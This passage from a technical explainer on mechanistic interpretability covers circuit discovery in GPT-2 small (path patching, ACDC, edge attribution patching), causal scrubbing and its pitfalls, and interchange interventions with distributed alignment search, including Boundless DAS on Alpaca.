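| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
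| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and give a similar signal |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they disabled all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by just 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers still disabled, other heads had taken over the copying.

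They judged the circuit by three criteria. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference when every node outside a given set is fixed at its mean activation. The symbol ∖ means "without".

- Faithfulness requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small. It was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which is the source of the 87% score that Miller and colleagues later reexamined.
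- Completeness requires |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| to be small for every subset *K* of the circuit. If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, removing the right *K* will damage the circuit much more than the model.
- Minimality requires every node *v* in the circuit to matter in some situation, so there must be some *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a large difference to *F*(*C*∖*K*).

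The circuit did worst on completeness. There are too many subsets to check, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search to maximize the gap. The first two kinds gave small gaps, but the greedy subsets gave gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no clear interpretation. On minimality, every node changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some *K*, though some changed it by little more than that.

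Faithfulness alone isn't enough. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or negative name movers differed from the full model by only 0.1, less than the 26-head circuit did, but tests with even random subsets showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that should make the model fail. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands something over. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. If the designers intended the model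 to work out who is giving what to whom, the circuit relies on a shortcut.

### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output, testing the incoming edges of each node one at a time. For each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and checks how much further the output moves from the full model's. With *H* for the graph that remains so far, it deletes the edge permanently if

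KL( *M* ‖ *H* without the edge ) − KL( *M* ‖ *H* ) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had identified by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run took eight minutes on a single GPU and found nine heads, all among the 26 previously identified.

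ACDC missed the negative name movers in that run. It found them only at a much lower threshold, where it also included heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the circuit it finds. If two edges can replace each other, it deletes the one it tests first and keeps the second.

Testing every edge separately is slow, and *Edge Attribution Patching* (EAP) avoids it with calculus. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates the effect of patching the edge from node *u* to node *v* as

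( *u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*) ) · ( gradient of *m* with respect to *v*'s input ).

Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimates. The estimate fails where the metric is flat. For example, if *m* = *a*² and patching changes *a* from 0 to 1, *m* rises by 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant called EAP-IG as a remedy. It averages the gradient over points between the two values. In this example the average is 1, which gives the correct effect.

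### Token positions and larger models

ACDC and EAP usually treat an edge as the same edge at every position in the text. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that this can make an edge appear irrelevant if it helps at one position and hurts at another. It can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above one that is crucial at a single position. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%.

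The PEAP method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention moves information between positions, with separate estimates for queries, keys and values. Since prompts differ in length, PEAP groups words by their role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can do the grouping, but the roles must come in the same order in every prompt. On the task of predicting a later year, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. PEAP also found smaller faithful circuits in Llama-3-8B.

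*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) extended circuit-finding to much larger models, with modular arithmetic as one of its tasks. In GPT-2 small, its method took 3 minutes to find a circuit of 341 edges that preserved 97% of the behavior, while the earlier method ACDC took 39 minutes to find one with 487 edges that preserved 95%. ACDC ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The new method found a circuit in Llama-70B in about eight hours, but that circuit had 8,923 edges and preserved only 82% of the behavior.

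Faster patching does not solve the problem of backup heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit by how much damage patching them did. The backup name movers scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups compensate when the name movers fail. When they held various later components at their original values to stop them compensating, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Path patching holds other heads fixed in a similar way.

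Nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed, so one approach averages over many choices. Its algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together, and the computation it needs does not grow with the number of heads. On five tasks in models up to Llama-3.1-8B, it was better than EAP-IG at identifying the heads a model needed for a task, with less damage to other tasks. It ranks heads but does not trace the routes between them.

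### Where information flows and what it means

Path patching compares a model's output after patching with the same model's original output, not with the right answer. In the earlier example with two coins and a third input *c*, suppose one model computes *a* AND *b* and another computes *a* OR *b*. Both perfectly satisfy the hypothesis that only the paths from the coins matter, even though the second gives wrong answers.

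As with resampling a whole node, the result depends on what differs between the paired inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it completes with another number 88.1% of the time. Replacing the number with a different one in the input to either of two particular heads left this figure almost unchanged. Replacing it with noise lowered the figure to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other. They suggest that these heads help detect that the word is a number, which patching one number for another cannot reveal because both prompts in a pair contain a number.

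Even when path patching identifies a route correctly, it does not show what information the route carries. The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. To separate these, Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that changed one cue and kept the other, and patched in the four heads' outputs from them. The results roughly followed the formula

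logit difference ≈ 2.31 *p* + 0.99 *t*.

Here *p* is 1 if the position cue is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's place. The name cue *t* is 1 if it is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns "Mary". The heads therefore send both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect. Path patching had shown which heads to examine, but to learn what those heads send, Wang and colleagues had to guess what it might be and construct sentences to test the guess.

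## How does causal scrubbing turn an explanation into a set of permitted resamplings?

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing an explanation of a model's behavior. The experimenter writes down which parts of the model matter and what each of them computes. An algorithm works out which activations could be replaced with ones from other inputs without hurting performance if the explanation were right. It then makes all of these replacements at once and measures how well the model still performs.

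The researchers wanted something like the automated tests programmers run on their code, because interpretability researchers at the time each had their own way of checking their conclusions. Two years later, Mueller and colleagues found that most studies still used their own checks.

### The parts of a hypothesis

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- *G* is the model's computational graph, usually extended to include the calculation of the loss.
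- *I* is the interpretation graph. It is usually much smaller, and its nodes compute features that a person can understand, such as whether the first number in the input is above 3.
- *c* is a map that assigns each node of *I* to its own node of *G*. Every edge in *I* must also exist between the matching nodes of *G*.

Any node of *G* without a counterpart in *I* counts as unimportant. For each remaining node, the experimenter claims only that two inputs with the same value of the node's feature are interchangeable there. The map does not specify how the activation encodes that feature.

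The experimenter may first rewrite *G* in any form that gives the same output on every input. For example, an activation *a* can be written as *b* + (*a* − *b*), where *b* is any prediction of *a*. This split lets the experimenter test whether the prediction *b* matters and the error *a* − *b* does not.

### The algorithm, step by step

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its label.
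2. Start at the output and look at each node that feeds directly into it.
3. If the interpretation graph includes that node as an input to the current one, draw a new input at random from those on which the node's claimed feature has the same value as on the reference input. The new input becomes the reference input for that node. Repeat from there with the nodes that feed into it.
4. If not, use the node's activation on an input drawn from the whole dataset. All the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one such draw.
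5. On reaching the model's input, feed in the current reference input. Compute forward from the values collected and record the loss.
6. Repeat many times and average.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model whose input is three numbers, *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃. The label is True if *z*₁ or *z*₂ is above 3. Nodes *A*, *B* and *C* each receive all three numbers, and *D* combines their results into an answer. Under the hypothesis, *A* represents whether *z*₁ is above 3, *B* represents whether *z*₂ is, *D* represents whether at least one of the two is, and *C* is unimportant. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), whose label is True. One run of the algorithm might go as follows.

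| Part of the model | What the new input must preserve | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | *z*₁ or *z*₂ is above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| *A* | *z*₁ is above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 9, 1) |
| *B* | *z*₂ is not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 1, 6) |
| *C* | Nothing | (0, 7, 3) |
| *z*₂ and *z*₃, as received by *A* | Nothing | (1, 5, 9) |
| *z*₁ and *z*₃, as received by *B* | Nothing | (7, 2, 2) |

*A* now receives (4, 5, 9), *B* receives (7, 1, 2) and *C* receives (0, 7, 3). Only the original input's label is kept. If the hypothesis is correct, *A* outputs yes, *B* outputs no, and *D* still outputs True. But if *A* really tests whether *z*₁ is above 4, it outputs no, and the model wrongly outputs False, even though it would have been right on the original input.

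*B* can change from yes to no in this run because *D* depends only on the combined result. Each step preserves the features of the input drawn in the previous step, and the original input no longer constrains it.

The draws do not favor unusual inputs. If *x* comes from the dataset at random and *x*′ then comes at random from the inputs that share its feature value, then

P(*x*′) = P(that feature value) · P(*x*′ | that feature value),

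which is just the ordinary frequency of *x*′. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, use this to prove that every node of the interpretation graph receives its normal mix of values. They also prove that the draws are otherwise as random as possible (the distribution has maximum entropy). In the terms used earlier, the algorithm tests whether a behavior holds for local reasons, with the interpretation graph as the small, named part of the computation.

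The causal scrubbing algorithm follows every route through the interpretation separately, as in a fully rewritten graph for path patching, so its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### What "loss recovered" leaves out

The usual score compares the scrubbed model's loss with the original model's loss and a baseline:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss).

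Suppose a model chooses between two equally common labels. Chance gives a loss of 0.69, the model's loss is 0.01, and the scrubbed model's loss is 0.08. The hypothesis recovers 0.61 of the model's 0.68 improvement over chance, or about 90%.

Despite this high percentage, the loss is eight times what it was. The percentage also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A loss of 0.08 could mean that the scrubbed model gives the right answer a probability of 92% on every input. It could also mean that the model performs as before on 98.5% of inputs and is confidently wrong on the rest, in which case the hypothesis has probably missed something specific.

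The percentage recovered also depends on the baseline. Chan and colleagues shuffle the labels rather than use chance as the baseline, so the model's answers are just as confident but unrelated to the inputs. If the model in the example always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%, shuffling produces a loss of 2.31, and the same scrubbed loss of 0.08 now counts as 97% recovered. They warn that the percentage "is not very meaningful as a fraction" and use it mainly to compare hypotheses.

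### Case study: a parenthesis classifier

Chan and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. It had a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99% on randomly generated strings.

The researchers believed from earlier work that the model runs two tests. The count test checks whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test reads from right to left and checks that the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones. A string is balanced if it passes both tests.

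Under the first hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 run the count test and head 2.1 runs the horizon test. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) Each scrubbed run uses five strings. The reference string supplies only the label. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each get a separate string with the same count-test result as the reference, head 2.1 gets one with the same horizon-test result, and everything else runs on a random string.

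| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 run the count test, and head 2.1 runs the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, and these two heads rely on the first symbol and on head 0.0's output there | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, and head 0.0 encodes the proportion of opening parentheses along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
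| The second hypothesis, and head 2.1 combines a separate horizon result from each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a more accurate formula for the horizon results | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| The fourth and sixth hypotheses together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Adding the check on the first symbol halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. But the first hypothesis had already scored 88% without it, and one could not tell from that score that a check was missing. Most of the later hypotheses score lower because they are more specific and so permit more replacements. Testing the last one mixes up to 51 strings in a single run. Its loss of 1.22 is almost exactly the sum of the losses of the two hypotheses it combines, 0.53 and 0.68.

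The 72% score makes the final hypothesis look more complete than it is. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, less than half the final scrubbed model's 1.22. With that constant model as the baseline, the final hypothesis would recover −113% and the best one 48%. The final hypothesis still captures something real about the model, since its scrubbed model is more accurate than the constant one, 82% to 74%. The scrubbed model's loss is high because it is very confident when it is wrong.

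### Case study: induction

In the second case study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the simple account of induction described earlier, in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers used text from the web and scored predictions only after tokens where induction often helps predict the next token.

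The original loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the model's two induction heads ran on a different text. A score of 0% in this study therefore means that a hypothesis does no better than scrubbing the induction heads entirely, and the whole scale covers a loss difference of only 0.053. The researchers scrubbed the heads' queries, keys and values separately and then together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
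|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, but four first-layer heads run without scrubbing for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| The third hypothesis, with three heads treated as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
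| The same, with a rule for where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the other three. Three claims that each look roughly right can therefore make a poor explanation together, as in the first row. The researchers described the experiment to some of the people who had proposed the simple account and asked them to guess the account's score. Their guesses were roughly right, so they apparently never thought the account was complete.

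The researchers were not satisfied with the highest-scoring hypothesis because it leaves four heads untouched and so explains little about what those heads do. They preferred the next hypothesis, which scores 86% but treats three of the four heads as if they attended only to the current token.

Most of these hypotheses specify only which routes matter, and scrubbing them amounts to path patching. The last one also specifies which content matters. The previous-token head often attends to other tokens after certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a period. The researchers used this rule to label each position typical or atypical, and swapped attention patterns only between positions with the same label. They acknowledge that the rule is crude, since "atypical" covers several different behaviors.

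### Why a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one

If a hypothesis is exactly right, none of the replacements it permits can change the behavior. A large increase in loss therefore means the hypothesis is wrong somewhere. A small increase is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right, because a false hypothesis can also predict the average loss correctly.

A hypothesis that is nearly right can still be clearly refuted. In the parenthesis classifier, a sign of imbalance at any one of up to 40 positions is enough for head 2.1 to push the answer toward "unbalanced". If the horizon formula is slightly off, so that 2% of the permitted replacements falsely indicate imbalance, the chance of drawing at least one of these in 40 independent draws is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. The fifth hypothesis in the table lost much of its score this way.

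Continuous features cause a similar problem because the algorithm swaps activations only between inputs on which the feature has exactly the same value. It therefore cannot test the claim that approximately equal values are interchangeable. Redwood Research considers it inconsistent to be this strict about replacements while accepting hypotheses that score well below 100%.

### Vague hypotheses pass more easily

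Causal scrubbing can lower a hypothesis's score only through the replacements the hypothesis permits, and a vague hypothesis permits few. In the earlier example with two coins, the copying model outputs *c*, which always equals the label *a* AND *b* in the training data. If the hypothesis is only that its output represents *a* AND *b*, the algorithm draws replacements only from inputs with the same label, so the copying model scores 100%. If the hypothesis also includes the claim that the output depends on *a* and *b* but not on *c*, the algorithm draws *c* separately and exposes the shortcut.

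If two features always coincide in the dataset, they divide the inputs into the same groups, and scrubbing cannot distinguish a node that detects one from a node that detects the other. Redwood Research adds that a mistaken label lowers the score only slightly even when the features are just highly correlated. The first parenthesis hypothesis scored well because most strings that pass the count test also pass the fuller check. The designers' preferred description can therefore score highly on a model that uses a shortcut, unless the description is detailed enough to distinguish the intended mechanism from the shortcut or the dataset contains inputs on which the two differ.

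Rare features also make a hypothesis hard to test. For example, only one web page may have a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317. If a hypothesis permits replacements only from pages with that property, the algorithm can only swap in the original page.

Scrubbing also treats each node of the interpretation as a black box, so a one-node hypothesis that a model sorts a list passes whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) notes that this is easy to forget when one method seems obvious. If the interpretation instead has separate nodes for the steps of quicksort, it should fail on a model that uses mergesort.

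### Errors that cancel out

Scheurer and colleagues tested how reliably the score reflects a hypothesis's accuracy by building small computational graphs whose workings they knew. One graph adds four digits in a fixed order. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits did not change the error, as expected, and the error generally grew with the number of additions a hypothesis got wrong.

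They also found false hypotheses that pass. Suppose two random bits have the label *first* XOR *second*, which is 1 when they differ, and the model simply outputs the first bit. It is right half the time. The hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the scrubbed model is also right half the time and the average error stays at 0.5. (Shuffled labels give 0.5 as well, so the formula for loss recovered would divide by zero.)

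In a second example, the model does much better than it would with shuffled labels. The input is a list of digits followed by −1 or +1, and the label is the sum. The model always outputs the correct sum plus 2. The hypothesis is that the model ignores the last element.

| True last element | Replacement | How often | Error before scrubbing | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
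| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 before and after the replacement, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Such cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly, because a replacement can then improve some answers while damaging others.

Cancellation can also happen between parts of a model. Redwood Research gives the example of a heuristic that other components suppress, as the negative name movers do in the indirect-object circuit. If a hypothesis omits those components, scrubbing removes their harmful effect, and the resulting gain in performance can hide the loss of another component that the hypothesis should have included.

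A third kind of cancellation occurs when scrubbing draws related errors independently, which makes the combined error smaller on average. Suppose a value contains two errors that are always equal, both +1 or both −1. Their sum is +2 or −2, so its average square is 4. If scrubbing draws them independently, the sum is zero half the time and the average square falls to 2. Chan and colleagues saw this in the parenthesis classifier. When they made the fifth hypothesis more specific by listing which earlier components supply each horizon result, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. The score rose because drawing those components from separate strings had weakened the false alarms.

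### Remedies

Scheurer and colleagues recommend making hypotheses as specific as possible, taking particular care with models that perform poorly, and checking the loss on individual inputs as well as the average. In the sum example, the loss changes by 2 on half of the inputs, so checking individual inputs reveals the problem. Researchers at Redwood told Scheurer and colleagues that Redwood had also begun to examine individual losses.

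Another option is to compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's outputs rather than with the labels. Chan and colleagues had decided against a stricter measure of this kind because an explanation would then also have to account for random noise in the model. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, a commenter replied that a component whose effects average out on one dataset may help or harm the model on another, so the researcher should want to know about it. The commenter's argument seems stronger for detecting shortcuts, since a shortcut matters because it behaves differently on other data.

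Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, suggested choosing the most damaging set of permitted replacements instead of a random one. In the sum example, an adversary could always replace the last element with +1. The error would then be 4 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, an average of 3, and the false hypothesis would fail. The 2022 work proposed a related scheme in which an adversary may add detail to a hypothesis in whatever way changes the score most. The researchers had not worked out how to do this when the adversary divides the model into parts other than those in the hypothesis.

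### Cases where scrubbing and causal abstraction disagree

Causal abstraction is a broader theory of what it means for a simple causal model to describe a complicated one. Its main test uses an interchange intervention, which sets a node to the value it takes on a second input, and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing, Causal Abstractions, and Related Methods* (Jenner et al., 2023) compares this test with causal scrubbing and locally consistent abstractions. The last method learns to translate activations into the interpretation's values, then checks each computational step separately. Each method accepts some explanations that another rejects.

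| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node carries the whole input | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The explanation's errors cancel on average | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| It includes invented steps that never affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| It fails only when separate routes from one node carry different inputs | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
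| It names only one of two identical circuits whose outputs the model averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |

The first explanation is as vague as possible. If every node carries all the information in the input, no activation is interchangeable with any other, so scrubbing replaces nothing and the score is perfect. An interchange intervention exposes the mistake by copying a node's activation from a run on a second input. If the node really carried the whole input, the model should then answer as it would for the second input, but a node that carries only *z*₁ will often fail to produce that answer.

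The difference arises because scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the behavior unchanged, and never checks whether the behavior changes when it should. When a reader proposed adding such checks, one of the developers answered that it might be a good idea, but that the replacements could put the model into states it doesn't normally enter, which might make a correct hypothesis fail.

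Scrubbing is also stricter because it can mix more inputs at once. Suppose *A* feeds into *B* and *C*, *B* feeds into *C* and *D*, and *C* feeds into *D*. In the ordinary graph, if both *B* and *C* are replaced, *D* no longer depends on the original input, so it can depend on at most two inputs at once. Scrubbing gives each of the three routes from *A* to *D* its own copy of *A*, so *D* can depend on three. Jenner and colleagues found that this is the only way in which scrubbing is stricter than all the other methods they considered.

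### How much researchers use it now

Causal scrubbing did not become a standard test. In a later review posted under the original article, Shlegeris wrote that there had been little follow-up, and suggested this was because the method is somewhat annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers were not very focused on checking whether their explanations were faithful. Shlegeris still considered it by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But Redwood stopped working on interpretability within months, partly because of the low scores, including mediocre ones for the indirect-object circuit. Shlegeris also thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of what happens in a non-toy model.

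Another commenter disagreed about the follow-up and listed several uses on very small models. In one, an explanation of how a network does modular addition held up well.

For larger models, researchers mostly use less demanding tests that do not require a claim about what each node computes. ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm described earlier, was inspired partly by causal scrubbing but needs only a dataset, a metric and a graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers statistical tests of whole circuits. It found that removing 20% of the edges from each of two published circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model. The 2026 circuit studies discussed above likewise measure how much of a behavior remains when they replace everything outside the circuit.

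Causal scrubbing still appears in both theoretical work and practical tools. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of many methods that a general framework can express. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an undated guide to a software toolkit, includes a script for causal scrubbing and another for ordinary activation patching.

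## How do interchange interventions test for the steps of an intended algorithm?

An interchange intervention replaces an activation that should matter, and the experimenter checks whether the new output matches what the intended algorithm predicts. Causal scrubbing instead replaces activations that should not matter and checks that the behavior stays the same. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) set out the interchange test. Geiger and colleagues later extended the theory behind it, causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is an accurate simplified description of a network.

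### Predicting the output of a swap

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and its designers intended it to compute (*a* + *b*) + *c*. They think a particular node holds *a* + *b*. To test this, the experimenter picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), and does the following:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note that *a* + *b* is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set *a* + *b* to 9 instead of 3. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
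3. Run the network on the source and save the node's activation.
4. Run the network on the base with the saved activation in place of the node's own, and check whether the output is 12.

The base alone gives 6 and the source alone gives 15, so a network cannot produce 12 by ignoring the swap or by answering as if it had received only the source.

A single correct prediction is still weak evidence. The table shows the output for different quantities the node might hold, assuming the network adds the node's value to the numbers not already included in it.

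| What the node holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the matching number in the base, so a node that holds any two of them gives 12. With the source (4, 6, 9), each possibility gives a different output. Experimenters therefore test many pairs of inputs.

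A node that the network doesn't use can pass a test that requires the output to stay the same, but it fails an interchange intervention that requires the output to change. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to find inputs that share a value, and never changes a value in the algorithm itself. They also note that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. But swapping *a* + *b* leaves the rest of the network as it was on the base input, so showing that the rest is irrelevant still requires resampling.

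### From single swaps to a whole algorithm

To test every step of an algorithm, the experimenter needs an alignment. In the basic version of the theory, this assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own set of neurons, with no overlap, and translates their activations into values of the variable. Neurons without a variable are ignored in the comparison. Write τ for the translation of the network's state and ω for the translation of interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

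τ( network's state after *i* ) = algorithm's state after ω(*i*).

The experimenter does not have to write out the translation for the intermediate steps. If *a* + *b* is 9 on some input, then the node's activation on that input counts as 9. The alignment fails if two inputs with different values of *a* + *b* produce the same activation.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The intended algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input has two triangles in the first pair and a triangle and a square in the second. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. If the first pair in the source input does not match, swapping its result into the base should change the answer to True, because both results are now "no match".

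With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Each of the two checks therefore has 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations when the two results come from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and verified that it agreed with the algorithm in every case.

Trained networks seldom agree perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

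IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts) / (all swaps tested).

If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. A network with perfect ordinary accuracy can still fail on swaps, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows with a small example.

An IIA of 50% or more may not be evidence that the model computes the intended step. If the shapes are random, a pair matches 1/3 of the time, so a swap changes the result for the first pair with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Swapping a node that has no effect on the answer would therefore give the predicted output in the other 5/9 of cases, for an IIA of 56%.

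In the earlier two-coin example, the intended algorithm computes *a* AND *b*, while the copying model outputs *c*, which always equals the correct label in the training data. Suppose the experimenter swaps only *a*, so the prediction is the source's *a* AND the base's *b*. The AND model scores 100%. The copying model scores 75% whether the experimenter swaps its node for *a*, which doesn't affect its output, or its node for *c*. But if the algorithm has only one variable, for the result *a* AND *b*, the copying model scores 100% when its node for *c* is swapped. The test therefore exposes the shortcut only if the designers specify the steps in enough detail for the shortcut to violate one of them.

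### Finding variables spread over many neurons

A network often spreads one variable over many neurons, each of which also helps hold other variables. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives two bits and stores them in two neurons as coordinates rotated by 20°. It then reverses the rotation and outputs 1 only if the bits add up to 2.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping the first bit should give (1, 1) and an output of 1. If the experimenter swaps the first neuron instead, its activation goes from 0.34 to 1.28, while the second neuron stays at 0.94. Rotated back, these values represent 0.88 and 1.32, which add up to 2.20, so the output is 0. The network holds the first bit separately, but not in a single neuron.

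Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the right rotation by gradient descent. It leaves the network's weights alone and trains an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) so that swapping certain rotated coordinates produces the output the algorithm predicts. If a variable occupies one direction *v*, a vector of length 1, the swap changes the base activation *h*₁ to

*h* = *h*₁ + ( *v* · *h*₂ − *v* · *h*₁ ) *v*,

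where *h*₂ is the source activation. Only the component along *v* changes. Since DAS is a trained model, the experimenter should measure IIA on pairs of inputs that it has not seen.

### How Alpaca compares prices

DAS requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions a variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number during training, and applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asked the model to say yes if an item's cost was between two given amounts and no otherwise. All amounts were between $0.00 and $9.99, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

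They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- The first checks whether the price is above the lower bound, then completes the comparison in one further step.
- The second checks the lower and upper bounds separately and then combines the results.
- The third finds the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of it.
- The fourth passes on the whole range as one variable and then checks whether it contains the price.

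Swaps can distinguish these algorithms, but tests of ordinary answers can't. Suppose the base is a price of $1.50 with a range of $2.00 to $6.00, and the source is a price of $9.00 with a range of $3.00 to $8.00. Both answers are no. If Alpaca checks the lower bound separately, swapping in the source's result for that check should change the base's answer to yes, because $9.00 is above the source's lower bound of $3.00 and $1.50 is below the base's upper bound of $6.00. Swapping in the source's midpoint, $5.50, should leave the answer at no, because $1.50 is $4.00 away from it and half the base's width is only $2.00. Swapping in the source's whole range should also give no.

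| Algorithm | Predicted answer after the swap | IIA with a random rotation | Highest IIA with Boundless DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check | Yes | 0.50 | 0.85 or above |
| Lower- and upper-bound checks | Yes | 0.50 | 0.85 or above |
| Distance from midpoint | No | 0.60 | About 0.72 |
| Whole range | No | 0.60 | About 0.72 |

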